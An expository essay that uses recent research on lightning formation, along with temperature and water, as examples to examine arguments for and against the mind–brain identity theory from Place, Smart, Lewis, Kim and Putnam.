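*Thunderstorm Charge Distribution Determination Using Cosmic Rays Induced Air Showers* (2025) reports that measurements with LOFAR, a radio telescope centred in the Netherlands, fit a cloud with a positively charged layer at the top, a main negative layer in the middle and another positive layer at the bottom. This is compatible with Franklin's observation that clouds were mostly negative and occasionally positive.

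Air is an insulator, but in a strong enough electric field it breaks down and conducts. A flash to the ground usually goes through these stages.

1. A leader forms in the cloud. This is a thin channel of ionized air, meaning air in which many atoms have lost electrons, and it can grow for kilometres. A negative leader heading for the ground advances in jumps, so it is called a stepped leader. It covers roughly 200 kilometres a second and takes some hundredths of a second to arrive.
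2. When the leader makes contact with the ground, or with a discharge rising from it, the charge stored along the channel drains into the earth. This is the return stroke. The bottom of the channel drains first, so a bright front races upwards at something like a third of the speed of light, while the electrons themselves move down. The current typically peaks at around 30,000 amperes. (A kettle draws about ten.)
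3. The current heats the channel, which glows.
4. The heated air expands faster than sound can travel, and the shock wave becomes thunder. Thunder rumbles because sound from the far parts of the channel arrives later.

More strokes often follow, each beginning with a dart leader that travels down the existing channel.

In *Atomic oxygen photometric temperature of lightning and its sub-processes with SOPAPILLA* (2026), Wemhoner, Leal and colleagues measured the temperatures of these stages in New Mexico. Hot oxygen atoms emit light at a few exact wavelengths, and the relative brightness at those wavelengths depends on how hot the atoms are. The team recorded the light at three of them, 777, 844 and 926 nanometres, just beyond the red end of the visible range. They also measured the continuous glow that hot ionized gas gives off between such wavelengths, to subtract it.

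The peak temperature of 23 return strokes averaged 34,800 kelvin, about six times the temperature of the Sun's surface. In Wemhoner and colleagues' fit, temperature rises as the current to the power 0.21, so doubling the current makes the channel only about 16 per cent hotter, though the data scatter widely around that line. Dart leaders averaged 15,100 kelvin. One nearby stepped leader averaged 25,000 kelvin, well above an earlier figure of about 15,000, but it may have been unusually powerful, since the stroke that followed it peaked at 74,000 amperes.

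In another flash, a weaker current kept flowing after each of four strokes, for about 300 milliseconds in total. The channel was still above 20,000 kelvin ten milliseconds after the first stroke. Several bright peaks spread over a good fraction of a second look like one flickering flash. In the 1870s, according to Molloy, Ogden Rood of Columbia College found that most flashes that look single are several flashes in quick succession.

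### How a flash begins

Air at ground-level pressure breaks down in a field of nearly three million volts per metre. The fields that balloons have measured inside storms are usually several times too weak, even allowing for the thinner air, so something else must help start the discharge. In 2025 two groups proposed different explanations.

In *Photoelectric Effect in Air Explains Lightning Initiation and Terrestrial Gamma Ray Flashes*, Pasko, Celestin and colleagues start from electrons that a thundercloud's electric field has accelerated almost to the speed of light. These electrons knock others loose, producing an avalanche. When they pass close to atomic nuclei they emit X-rays, some of which travel back towards where the avalanche began. There the X-rays eject new electrons from air molecules through the photoelectric effect, and each of these can start another avalanche, so the process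 grows explosively within a small region. It would also explain why thunderclouds emit bursts of gamma rays from places where instruments detect hardly any light or radio noise.

In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *New research unravels the mysteries of lightning's origins* (2025), Xuan-Min Shao says that scientists "still don't fully understand" how lightning starts. His group proposes that showers of particles from cosmic rays set off the flashes. These showers contain positrons, which have the mass of electrons but a positive charge. *Cosmic rays may be the elusive spark for lightning here on Earth* reports that Shao thinks the positrons could explain why, in the group's radio data, the current in the first spark did not point the same way as the discharge.

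Neither proposal has settled the matter. According to *High-Energy Atmospheric Radiation* (2025), the photoelectric model covers events lasting microseconds to milliseconds and does not directly account for the gamma-ray glows in clouds that last seconds or minutes. The physicist Joseph Dwyer suggests in Scientific American's *Mysterious Gamma-Ray Flashes May Be Missing Link for Lightning Bolts* that the radiation partly discharges some regions of a storm, which strengthens the electric field in others, perhaps enough to start a flash.

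Textbooks describe negative leaders as advancing in steps, but Lourens, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Filamentary dynamics in fan-like structures in high-altitude lightning discharges*, made very sharp radio images of a leader some kilometres up and found that what had looked like a step was a fan of filaments. Each filament was about a metre wide or less and grew smoothly for hundreds of metres at about 100 kilometres a second. They don't yet know why the filaments keep forming fans, or whether leaders closer to the ground behave the same way.

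Their paper opens by calling lightning a "well-known but poorly understood electrical discharge process". Everybody in these disputes agrees that lightning is an electrical discharge, and the rival mechanisms are all ways of starting one. A person can know what something is without knowing what sets it off, so an identity theorist can say that a brain process is a pain without knowing how the brain produces that process. However, once there is a discharge, physicists can explain why there is a flash and a bang. Critics of the identity theory complain that nobody can do the equivalent for pain, even when the brain process is given.

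### Which part of this is lightning?

A lightning flash involves light, a column of hot gas and a current, so "lightning is an electrical discharge" is less precise than it sounds. To read the sentence as a strict identity, we have to say which of the three lightning is.

Lightning is the discharge, not the light it gives off. Molloy warned his audience against supposing that the flash they saw was the electricity itself passing across, since the light is only an effect of the discharge. We see lightning by means of its light, much as we see a lamp. Leibniz's law gives the same result, because the light travels to an observer ten kilometres away and carries no charge, while the discharge stays where it is. If "lightning" meant the light, the philosophers' favourite example of a true identity would be false. People do sometimes speak as if it meant the light, as when they talk of lightning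 "lighting up the sky", but they also say that lightning splits trees and kills cattle, and a third of Franklin's list is about damage.

The hot channel is a better candidate, but it is a column of air, and that air exists before and after the flash. Some lightning also has little or no hot channel. *Detection and Analysis of an Upward Jet-Like Electrical Discharge* (Lang, 2026) describes an example that hit a NASA research aircraft above a storm in July 2023. The discharge was purplish, strong in ultraviolet and weak in infrared, and the researchers concluded that it consisted mostly of streamers, which, unlike leaders, leave no hot conducting channel. Satellite sensors that look for lightning in the infrared can miss such discharges, which Lang still counts as lightning.

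The best remaining answer is the current, or more precisely the whole process in which charge breaks through the air and flows, including the leaders as well as the bright strokes. Wemhoner and colleagues likewise call leaders and return strokes "sub-processes" of lightning. The boundary is still a little vague. Some of the events that may start a flash give off no detectable light, and some occur without any flash following. Physicists tend to describe these events as initiating lightning, though they are electrical discharges too.

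Place's wording, "a motion of electric charges", is true of lightning, but also of a current in a wire and of a nerve impulse, in which charged atoms cross the membrane of a cell. It puts lightning in a broad category, as "a whale is a mammal" does for whales, but belonging to that category is not the same as being lightning. "An electrical discharge" is narrower but still covers the spark from a doorknob. A description true of all lightning and nothing else would have to be something like "a large, sudden discharge through the open air between regions that natural processes have charged". It could not require a thundercloud, because the ash clouds of volcanoes also produce lightning.

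Smart was more specific, describing lightning as a discharge to the earth from a cloud of "ionized water-molecules". According to current physics, however, the charge in a thundercloud is on pellets and crystals of ice, not on ionized molecules of vapour. Ionization does matter in the lightning channel, but the ions there come mostly from nitrogen and oxygen. Most lightning also never reaches the earth. Smart's full description is therefore false as a strict identity, but his argument needed only "electrical discharge", which is correct.

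The identity theorists' claim about the mind was broad, which made it less likely to be wrong. "A process in the brain" is as broad as "a motion of electric charges", because the process that keeps a sleeper breathing is also a process in the brain. A claim about what pain in particular is has to be more specific, and so risks a mistake like Smart's.

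## What justifies saying "is" instead of "always goes with"

A regular correlation doesn't by itself justify saying "is", as Place showed in 1956 with the example of the tides. The highest tides come soon after a new or a full moon, so someone could work out a good deal about the moon from records of the water level alone. Yet nobody concludes that the tides are the moon, or that a tide table is a record of the moon's phases. Physicists must have had some further reason to say that lightning is an electrical discharge, and Place wanted to know whether scientists could have the same reason to say that experience is a brain process.

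### Explaining the observation as well as the event

Place proposed that two sets of observations are of the same event, as in the case of lightning, if the scientific ones, together with the relevant theory, provide "an immediate explanation" of what ordinary people observe.

1. Somebody outdoors reports a flash.
2. Physicists find that electric charge moved through the air at that time and place.
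3. According to their theory, such a movement produces just the kind of stimulation in the eye that leads people to report a flash.
4. The movement of charge therefore explains the report, and there is no need to suppose that the person saw some further event.

The moon doesn't explain a harbourmaster's reading in this way. It moves the water, and the water moves the gauge.

The word "immediate" doesn't quite capture the difference. A discharge also affects the eye only indirectly, through light, so the light explains the report more immediately than the discharge does. Taken literally, the test would identify lightning with the light. A burglar, too, may explain the footprint a detective sees in a flower bed, but as Smart remarked, it is not the true nature of a footprint to be a burglar.

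These cases differ in what the observer is talking about. The harbourmaster is reporting the height of the water, which is an intermediate cause between the moon and his reading. The person in the storm is reporting whatever lit up the sky, and the light is only her means of seeing it. So the test works if we already know roughly what the everyday report is about. In a 1960 paper that Polger quotes, Place treated the test as a logical condition, which philosophers had to settle before anyone took up the empirical question.

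Suppose someone stares at a red lamp, then looks at a white wall and says that she has a green after-image. Place thought that physiologists such as Sherrington despaired of explaining such reports because they committed what he called the "phenomenological fallacy", the mistake of supposing that she is describing a green object on a sort of inner cinema screen. On his view, she is reporting only an experience like that of seeing a patch of green light.

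The physiologist's job is then more manageable. He must find the process that normally goes on in her brain when she looks at green light and leads her to say so, and show that the same sort of process is going on now. He must also explain how she can tell the two situations apart, and how she learned to add "it looks" or "it seems" when she suspects there is no green light.

If physiologists managed all this, they would have explained everything she says. But Sherrington had asked why a person sees the sun, not why she says that she does. An epiphenomenalist can accept the whole explanation and add that the same brain process produces a non-physical experience, which has no influence on her report. Place's test cannot rule this out.

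### Gosse's fossils and Feigl's danglers

Smart thought that Place was partly right and partly wrong to call the identity theory a scientific hypothesis. Evidence can decide between the identity theory and the view that sensations are processes in the heart, liver or kidneys, and it overwhelmingly favours the brain because the other organs are not complex enough. But no conceivable experiment could decide between the identity theory and epiphenomenalism, since both predict the same brain events and the same behaviour.

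Smart compared the second dispute with one from nineteenth-century geology. The English naturalist Philip Gosse held that the earth was only about six thousand years old and had come into existence with its twisted rock strata, signs of erosion and fossils already in place. Smart set the theology aside and imagined someone who holds that the universe began in 4004 BC in that condition. This theory is consistent with all possible evidence, but no scientist would take it seriously. It leaves millions of facts unexplained, including the shape of pterodactyl bones, which the usual account explains by the evolution of pterodactyls from earlier animals.

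For epiphenomenalists, the inexplicable facts are laws. A typical law of physics can be combined with others to make predictions. For example, we can use the law that relates a charge to the electric field around it, together with the laws of motion, to predict how a cork ball will swing between two jars. A law that a certain brain process produces an orange after-image could not be combined with others in this way, because the after-image would have no effects. Smart called sensations "nomological danglers", a phrase Feigl had used for the laws themselves. These laws would connect events that anyone can check with events that only one person can. People would have to accept many such laws without explanation, as Gosse's followers had to accept the fossils.

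The comparison with Gosse is a little unfair to dualists. We have no reason to prefer Gosse's theory, whereas dualists believe they have a reason to prefer theirs, because neural descriptions seem to leave out what it is like to be in pain. Simplicity can decide between theories only if they do equally well in other respects. Smart accepted this, and offered his simplicity argument on the condition that no cogent philosophical argument forces us into dualism.

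### An invisible companion for lightning

Someone could raise Smart's difficulty for lightning too. Suppose she believes that every electrical discharge in a storm produces a second event, a "glimmer", which affects nothing, so no instrument could detect it. She then says that lightning is the glimmer and not the discharge, and that physicists have discovered only what lightning always goes with.

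No experiment could show that glimmers don't exist, and the best reason not to believe in them is that we don't need them to explain anything. But physicists can say what lightning is without disproving glimmers. Lightning splits steeples, kills cattle and makes people see a flash. Glimmers do none of these things, so even if they exist, they aren't lightning.

This suggests a similar argument about pain. Pain makes people wince, take aspirin and complain to their doctors. If the epiphenomenalist's non-physical events cause none of these things, perhaps they aren't pains.

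### Lewis's argument from causal roles

The American philosopher David Lewis (1966), in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, developed this line of thought into an argument that the identity theory follows from what materialists already believe. Because his argument does not rely on simplicity, he could set aside Richard Brandt's doubt about whether the theory is simpler than every form of dualism.

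1. An experience is, by definition, whatever state plays a certain causal role. This means that certain things typically cause it and that it typically causes certain other things, including behaviour and further experiences.
2. Physical science can in principle explain every physical event without bringing in non-physical causes.
3. Behaviour is physical, so nothing non-physical causes it.
4. Therefore nothing non-physical plays the causal role of an experience, and experiences are physical states.

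Lewis added that neural states are the only physical states we know of that could plausibly play these roles.

His model was a combination lock on a bicycle chain. Being unlocked is the state that typically results from setting the right combination and typically allows the lock to open when someone pulls it gently. A person can know this without knowing what is inside the lock. Inside is a row of slotted discs, and setting the combination lines up the slots, which lets the lock open. So for locks of this kind, being unlocked is having the slots in line, not a further state that always accompanies the alignment.

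Epiphenomenalists might answer that, if a law ties each non-physical experience to a brain state, the experience is as good a candidate as the brain state for the cause of the behaviour. Lewis replied that a machine's "power on" light doesn't make the motor run, even if the light is on whenever the current is. He had more respect for ordinary dualists, who think that non-physical pains make people wince. Their view conflicts with the second premise, so progress in physiology could refute it.

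Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, gave a shorter version:

1. Pain is the state that occupies causal role R (by definition).
2. Neural state N is the state that occupies causal role R (by physiology).
3. Therefore pain is neural state N.

Lewis meant this as a correction to the usual account of theoretical identity statements in general, which holds that scientists first discover that two things go together and then decide to call them one thing because it makes their theories simpler. He thought that an identity follows logically from the meaning of the everyday term and the discovery of what fits it, so nobody has to make a decision.

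He illustrated this with a detective who tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. Last week Y and Z met in a bar in Reading, on Tuesday night Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. The guests have never heard the names X, Y and Z before, but they understand them from the story, because the names stand for whichever three people did these things. If the guests then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did them, and nobody else did, they must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

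Let T be the detective's whole story, written as a single sentence. If we replace the three names with blanks, we get a formula, T[x], which is true of some trios of people and not of others. We can then define X, Y and Z as the only trio of which T[x] is true. Once we know which three people make up that trio, it follows that they are X, Y and Z. The definition also allows for small mistakes in the story. If Y went to the attic at 11:37 and not at 11:17, no trio fits exactly, but the names still stand for the three people who come closest.

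For mental states, the story consists of the platitudes everyone knows about how these states relate to each other, to what happens to us and to what we do. These might include that damage to the body tends to cause pain and that people in pain tend to want it to stop. "Pain" then stands for whatever state comes closest to fitting the platitudes about pain.

Lightning fits this pattern well. People knew it as whatever in storms causes the flash, the thunder and the damage, and an electrical discharge turned out to cause them.

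### Is pain whatever plays the role of pain?

The part of Lewis's argument that goes beyond physiology depends on the premise about definition, which he did not claim to have proved. He argued that the premise keeps what was right in behaviourism, that certain typical causes and effects seem to be part of the meaning of "pain", while avoiding its difficulties. A behaviourist has trouble with a perfect actor who pretends to be in pain for the rest of his life, and with a totally paralysed person who is in pain but can't show it. Lewis's definition allows for such unusual cases because it mentions only typical causes and effects.

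Lewis admitted that nobody ever introduced the word "pain" the way the detective introduced "X". He called the story that somebody did a myth, but a good one if our words mean what they would have meant if the story were true. As evidence that they do, he pointed out that many philosophers had found behaviourism plausible, which would be surprising if the platitudes had nothing to do with what the words mean.

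This evidence supports a connection between pain and its role, but it doesn't show that the role fully defines pain. We also know pain by how it feels. A state might make people wince and take aspirin without hurting, and many people would say it was not pain. Nobody objects that something might flash, thunder and split trees in the right way and still not be lightning. Eronen (2014), in *Hypothetical Identities*, takes it as well known that what experiences are like is hard to define in terms of causes and effects. If that is right, the argument may identify the state that makes us wince without identifying how pain feels.

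One response is to weaken the premise. According to Block's *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground*, Frank Jackson presents the identity of temperature and molecular energy as an argument of the same form and allows two readings of the first premise. The role may give the meaning of the everyday term, or it may only fix its reference. The second reading is easier to believe, but it still requires that the state the role picks out is pain itself and not merely what produces pain, which the epiphenomenalist denies.

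Block has a different objection. Suppose that different physical states play the role of pain in humans and in octopuses, and that the two states feel alike. Block argues that a materialist has to find a physical similarity that explains why they feel alike. Lewis's argument identifies which state is pain in each animal, but the only similarity it establishes between the states is that each plays the role. Similarly, we can say that phenobarbital and diazepam pills each contain something that causes sleep, although the two drugs are different chemicals. Lewis could reply that feeling alike is just playing the same role, but that is hard to accept unless one already accepts his definition.

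According to Morris's *Theoretical Identities as Explanantia and Explananda* (2011), identity theorists today generally reject Lewis's claim that the identities follow from the meanings of words together with scientific discoveries. They therefore need another reason to accept the identities.

### Does an identity explain a correlation?

Christopher Hill, Brian McLaughlin and others have argued that we should believe the identity theory because it explains why experiences and brain states go together. Eronen sets out the argument in this form:

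1. For every kind of conscious experience there is a kind of physical state such that, as a matter of law and not of coincidence, a creature has the experience if and only if it is in that physical state.
2. One possible explanation is that the experience and the physical state are identical.
3. No other explanation is as good.
4. Therefore they are identical.

Jaegwon Kim had already described the reasoning behind the second premise in 1966, in a passage that Morris quotes. A correlation "cries out for an explanation", and if we ask why people are in pain when and only when they are in a certain brain state, saying that pain is that brain state seems to be a complete answer.

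Kim later rejected this kind of argument in "Explanatory Arguments for Type Physicalism and Why They Don't Work", a chapter of his 2005 book. One of his objections is that an identity lets us redescribe a fact but doesn't explain anything. Suppose physicists have explained why H2O molecules form a lattice when their average energy falls. If we add that water is H2O, temperature is average molecular energy and freezing is lattice formation, we can say why water freezes when it gets colder. In Kim's view, we have only repeated the physicists' explanation in everyday words, because both descriptions are of the same fact.

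Morris reports Ned Block's reply that explanation depends on how we describe the fact. Someone can know that a lattice is forming without knowing that the water is freezing, and similarly, an explanation of why the lattice forms need not explain why the water freezes. This seems right, though incomplete. Someone who understands how a discharge makes air glow will not understand why lightning is bright until they learn that lightning is a discharge.

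But a dualist can offer a similar explanation. If there is a law that pain accompanies C-fibre stimulation, then that law and the fact that someone's C-fibres are firing explain why he is in pain. The identity theorist's explanation is better because it doesn't leave a law unexplained. Smart had already claimed this advantage when he complained about danglers.

Kim also objected that scientists explain correlations by looking for a common cause or a single underlying process, not by identifying the correlated things with each other. McLaughlin's counterexample was James Clerk Maxwell's conjecture, in the 1860s, that light consists of electromagnetic waves. According to McLaughlin, this identity explains why light occurs where and only where electromagnetic waves of the right kind do.

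Eronen thinks Maxwell's case shows that identities can explain, but not that they explain correlations of this sort. Maxwell calculated the speed of electromagnetic waves and found it very close to the measured speed of light. The identity explained why two apparently different things shared a property, not why they always occurred together. It remained a hypothesis until Heinrich Hertz showed in the 1880s that electromagnetic waves also reflect, refract and interfere as light does.

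Franklin's best evidence about lightning was also a match between properties, since charge collected in a storm behaved like charge from a glass globe. But properties that merely occur together are often distinct. For example, fermions, which include electrons and protons, are exactly the particles whose spin is half of an odd number, but Eronen denies that being a fermion is the same property as having such a spin.

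Eronen concludes that this argument for the identity theory lacks the scientific precedent its defenders claim, not that the theory is false. His examples suggest that a better argument would need a match between several properties of an experience and several properties of a brain process, measured independently.

### Assuming the identity first

The philosophers Robert McCauley and William Bechtel argue in *Explanatory Pluralism and the Heuristic Identity Theory* (2001) that the debate starts in the wrong place, because identities in the sciences of the mind and brain are premises of research rather than conclusions. Scientists assume early on, with little evidence, that a psychological process is a particular brain process, and they do so because the two descriptions don't yet match. If there is only one process, then by Leibniz's law whatever psychologists discover about it should also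 be true of what neuroscientists are studying, and vice versa. Each group therefore has a reason to look for things it would otherwise have ignored.

Their main example is vision. In the late nineteenth century, most researchers believed that the brain processes visual information in the occipital lobe, at the back of the head, while David Ferrier favoured another region, the angular gyrus. Better evidence came from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, when a new type of bullet left some wounded soldiers blind in only part of their field of view. Tatsuji Inouye compared the blind areas with the sites of the wounds and mapped the visual field onto the occipital lobe.

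In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that cells in the area now called V1 respond to bars of light at particular angles. This is only a small part of what seeing involves, so it was wrong to identify the visual centre with V1 alone. Researchers responded by proposing more precise identities. Semir Zeki found that cells in an area called V4 respond to the wavelength of light, and that cells in another area respond to movement in particular directions. By the 1990s researchers had identified at least thirty-three areas that process visual information.

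Such hypotheses are open to test. If normal activity in V4 is the processing of information about wavelength, then damage to V4 should disturb people's experience of colour in specific ways. Each successful prediction supports the identity indirectly, as it would any other hypothesis, and may also lead scientists to revise it. (Researchers still disagreed about whether colour is V4's main business.)

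Franklin had reasoned in the same way when he assumed that lightning was electricity, guessed that pointed metal would draw it off as it did electricity, and proposed an experiment to find out.

McCauley and Bechtel accept Kim's 1966 point that any observation that confirms an identity also confirms the corresponding correlation. They reply that scientists can use an identity to develop explanations and further experiments, whereas a correlation is one more thing to explain.

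This is partly a claim about what stimulates scientists, and a dualist might say that correlations stimulate her enough. She could predict that damage to V4 will disturb colour experience, and run the same experiments. But an identity supports predictions that a correlation doesn't. The tides go with the moon, but nobody expects them to share its properties. If lightning is an electrical discharge, however, it must have every property that the discharge has. Someone who assumes that pain is a brain process must likewise expect the two to match in every respect, and so takes a greater risk of being wrong than someone who assumes only a correlation.

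It is less clear how to take that risk with the hurtfulness of pain. Eronen asks what new hypotheses an identity between a neural property and a phenomenal property would suggest, and what tests could confirm or refute it. Researchers can check whether a brain process starts and stops with a pain, whether it grows as the patient rates the pain higher, and whether the same drugs reduce both. But a dualist who believes in strict enough laws linking brain and mind expects these matches too.

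## Water, temperature and pain: does one everyday kind match one scientific kind?

The type identity theory matches a whole mental kind, such as pain, with a whole physical kind, and philosophers have often cited water and temperature as precedents. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, gives the standard statement that something is water if and only if it is H2O. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, first published under another title in 1967, treats it as settled physics that temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy. Both statements are only roughly right, and their exceptions affect what an identity theorist can claim about pain.

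### Temperature

Philosophers often write "heat is molecular motion", but Putnam's example is about temperature, which is a different quantity from heat. Heat is energy that passes from one body to another because the first is hotter. Temperature determines which way the energy goes, and two bodies in contact exchange energy until their temperatures are equal. A warm bath gives out far more heat than a cup of boiling water as they cool to room temperature, though the cup starts out hotter.

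Physicists got to it by combining two equations. One came from measurements on thin gases, whose pressure P, volume V and temperature T obey PV = NkT. Here N is the number of molecules, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), and T is in kelvin, counted from absolute zero. The other came from mechanics. If a gas is a crowd of tiny particles, its pressure comes from their collisions with the walls, and Newton's laws give PV = (2/3)N × the mean translational kinetic energy. Translational energy is the energy a molecule has from travelling, as opposed to spinning. The left-hand sides are the same, so:

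mean translational kinetic energy = (3/2)kT

For nitrogen at 300 kelvin, a warm day, the mean kinetic energy is 1.5 × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300, or about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule. A nitrogen molecule has a mass m of about 4.65 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms, and kinetic energy is ½mv², so a molecule with the mean energy travels at about 517 metres per second. A hydrogen molecule is fourteen times lighter and travels nearly four times as fast at the same temperature, so temperature corresponds to mean kinetic energy rather than speed.

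The word "translational" matters too, because total kinetic energy doesn't determine which way heat flows. Nitrogen molecules also spin, which brings their total kinetic energy to (5/2)kT, whereas argon consists of single atoms and has only the translational (3/2)kT. So argon at 310 kelvin has less kinetic energy per particle than nitrogen at 300 kelvin, yet heat flows from the argon to the nitrogen.

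The word "mean" in "mean kinetic energy" also matters because, as the physicist Kittel points out, nobody speaks of a single gas atom as having a temperature that rises and falls with its kinetic energy.

With these qualifications, the equation also holds closely for the atoms in liquids and in most solids at ordinary temperatures. But there are at least three cases where it fails:

- **Radiation.** If we pump all the air out of a hot oven, the space inside still contains thermal radiation, which has a definite temperature, but there are no molecules for it to be the energy of. Smart himself, writing later in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, admitted that "heat is molecular motion" is not quite true because of radiant heat.
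- **Very cold gases.** Atoms of the type called fermions cannot share a quantum state. As a gas of them approaches absolute zero, they fill up states of higher and higher energy, and their mean kinetic energy levels off well above zero. Atoms of the other type, bosons, crowd into the lowest state, and their mean energy drops below (3/2)kT. Two such gases can have the same temperature and very different mean kinetic energies.
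- **Spins.** The nuclei in some crystals behave like tiny magnets that point either with a magnetic field or against it. They can have a temperature of their own, different from that of the crystal around them, and it has nothing to do with how fast anything moves.

Physicists have a definition of temperature that covers all of these. A body's entropy S is k times the logarithm of the number of ways its parts can be arranged, given its total energy U. Its temperature T is defined by 1/T = ∂S/∂U, so a body is cold if a little extra energy raises its entropy a lot and hot if the same energy raises it only a little. *Entropy and Temperature* derives this from the principle that bodies in equilibrium have the same temperature. When two bodies are in equilibrium, moving a little energy from one to the other cannot increase their total entropy, so ∂S/∂U must be the same for both. For a thin gas,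 the definition gives the familiar (3/2)kT.

Temperature defined by how entropy changes with energy can be negative for nuclear spins. Suppose there are 100 nuclei, and pointing against a magnetic field takes more energy than pointing with it. There is only one arrangement in which all of them point with the field. There are 100 in which one points against it, and about 10²⁹ in which fifty do. The number then falls, back to 100 when ninety-nine point against the field and to one when they all do. Adding energy past the halfway mark therefore lowers the entropy, which makes the temperature negative. Edward Purcell and Robert Pound produced this state in 1951, in a crystal of lithium fluoride, by reversing a magnetic field faster than the nuclei could follow. The spins were hotter than any body at a positive temperature, not colder than absolute zero, because they would have given up energy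 to any such body. Kinetic energy is never negative, so their temperature could not be an average of kinetic energies.

Physicists kept temperature as a single quantity and described it more abstractly, though they could have decided that the word stands for one thing in a gas and another in an empty oven. HyperPhysics' *A More General View of Temperature* calls the entropy definition less intuitive than the molecular-energy definition but more reliable and more general. "Temperature is mean kinetic energy" is therefore true within a large domain, and the identity based on entropy is true everywhere.

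### Water

Pure water is more than a collection of H2O molecules, so the formula H2O is less safe than it seems. At any moment about one molecule in 550 million has lost a hydrogen nucleus to a neighbour, leaving two charged fragments, or ions, which is why even pure water conducts electricity slightly. Hydrogen bonds link the other molecules to their neighbours. These bonds break and re-form within trillionths of a second, so the liquid is a constantly shifting network of clusters, which can freeze or boil, though a single H2O molecule can't.

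The philosopher of chemistry Paul Needham argues from facts like these that "water is H2O" is less informative than philosophers suppose. It gives the proportions in which hydrogen and oxygen combine, but not the microscopic structure of the liquid, which is much more complicated. He also thinks chemists can tell whether two samples are the same substance from how they behave in bulk, for instance when mixed, without mentioning molecules.

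Michael Weisberg uses isotopes to argue that everyday kinds and chemical kinds don't match neatly. Heavy water is water made with deuterium, a form of hydrogen whose nucleus is about twice as heavy as usual. It freezes at nearly 4 °C, and animals die if it replaces too much of the water in their bodies. Chemists classify it with ordinary water for some purposes and separately for others. Weisberg concludes that "water is H2O" is true only once we specify which chemical classification we have in mind.

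Hasok Chang describes how chemists came to accept the formula H2O. John Dalton wrote water as HO, and chemists disagreed about the formula for about half a century, because they couldn't count atoms directly and several systems of formulas worked reasonably well. This history is a useful reminder that chemists didn't arrive at H2O just by looking closely at water. Chang thinks science benefits from keeping more than one such system in use.

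Robin Hendry defends the identity by stating it more carefully. In his view, water is the substance that forms when H2O molecules come together and interact spontaneously. The ions and clusters don't count against this version, since that interaction produces them. Isotopes don't either, because chemists classify elements by the electric charge of the nucleus and not by its mass, so deuterium is hydrogen and heavy water is a kind of water.

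Hendry's version seems to be enough for a strict identity, like the one between lightning and a whole discharge. Weisberg's point about purposes still holds, because somebody had to decide that charge matters more than weight, but that decision affects only borderline cases. Every sample of water contains hydrogen and oxygen, whereas a vacuum can have a temperature without containing any molecules. According to Putnam, pain is less like water than the identity theorists needed it to be.

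### Putnam's objection

Putnam argued that if pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain, the brains of mammals, reptiles and molluscs must all be capable of that state. He included molluscs because octopuses, which are molluscs, certainly feel pain in his view. No creature incapable of pain could be in the state, and it must be a law of nature that any extraterrestrial that feels pain would be in it too.

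Putnam allowed that pain could have the same physical basis in every species that feels it. Octopus and mammal eyes evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, yet have very similar structures, so evolution might always converge in the case of pain too. But he considered this an ambitious hypothesis, and a riskier one because identity theorists made the same claim about every psychological state. If a mammal and an octopus can both be hungry, and hunger has a different physical basis in each, the general theory is false. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that at least one such case exists.

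The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out the argument like this:

1. Some mental kinds are multiply realizable, meaning that different physical kinds can realize them.
2. If different physical kinds can realize a mental kind, it is not identical with any one of them.
3. So some mental kinds are not identical with any one physical kind.

The second premise follows from the nature of strict identity. If pain were identical both with state A, which humans in pain are in, and with state B, which octopuses in pain are in, then A and B would be identical, but we have supposed that they differ. An identity theorist could define a new state, "A or B", and identify pain with that. Putnam replied that this "does not have to be taken seriously". Joining the exceptions with "or" would rescue any claimed identity.

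Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He modelled an organism as a machine with a table that gives, for each internal state and each sensory input, the probabilities of its next state and its movements. To be in pain is to have the right sort of table and to be receiving inputs that rank very low among the machine's preferences and normally come from sensors that signal damage. The table describes how the states lead to one another but not what they are made of, so a brain, a computer or even a body with an immaterial soul could fit it. The last possibility is odd because most of the theory's supporters adopted it as materialists.

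He expected this hypothesis to do better mainly because of how we attribute such states. We call an animal thirsty if it looks for something to drink and stops when it has had enough. Animals that behave alike probably have a similar functional organization, but their behaviour is much weaker evidence that their physical details are similar. Psychological laws therefore seem more likely than neurophysiological ones to hold across species.

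This is a good reason to think that thirst is a functional state. It is less persuasive for pain, because a creature might have the right table and not feel pain. Lewis's definition faced the same objection.

### One winning number a week

In a 1969 review, Lewis answered Putnam by comparing pain to a winning lottery number. The claims that there is only one winning number, that it is 03, and that it is 61 seem to contradict each other until we add that there is one winning number per week, and that 03 won this week and 61 won last week. Similarly, there may be one state that is pain for each type of nervous system, C-fibre stimulation in humans and something else in molluscs. In his summary in the *Bibliography of the Writings of David Lewis*, Lewis goes further and allows that mental terms may stand for different brain states in different individuals.

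Philosophers of science including Berent Enç, Clifford Hooker and Patricia Churchland supported this reply with the example of temperature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they pointed out that temperature is a textbook case of successful reduction, even though it is one thing in a gas, another in a solid, another in a plasma and another in a vacuum. Gases and solids are a poor contrast, since at ordinary temperatures the atoms of most solids have the same mean kinetic energy, (3/2)kT, as the atoms of a gas. Radiation and spins are better examples. An identity that holds only within a domain can still be respectable science.

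Jaegwon Kim gave such identities a general form, in which a creature with a nervous system of structure S is in pain if and only if it is in physical state P. P would be different for a different structure. He expected the structures to be narrower categories than species.

This has three costs for the identity theorist.

Lewis accepted that "pain" does not name one physical kind. It works something like "the winning number", a description that picks out different things in different settings. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), he held that it is contingent which state plays the role that defines pain. A human and an octopus that are both in pain share the property of being in some state or other that plays this role. Lewis did not identify this property with pain, though it is very close to what Putnam meant by pain. Lewis remarked that he didn't know whether he was a functionalist.

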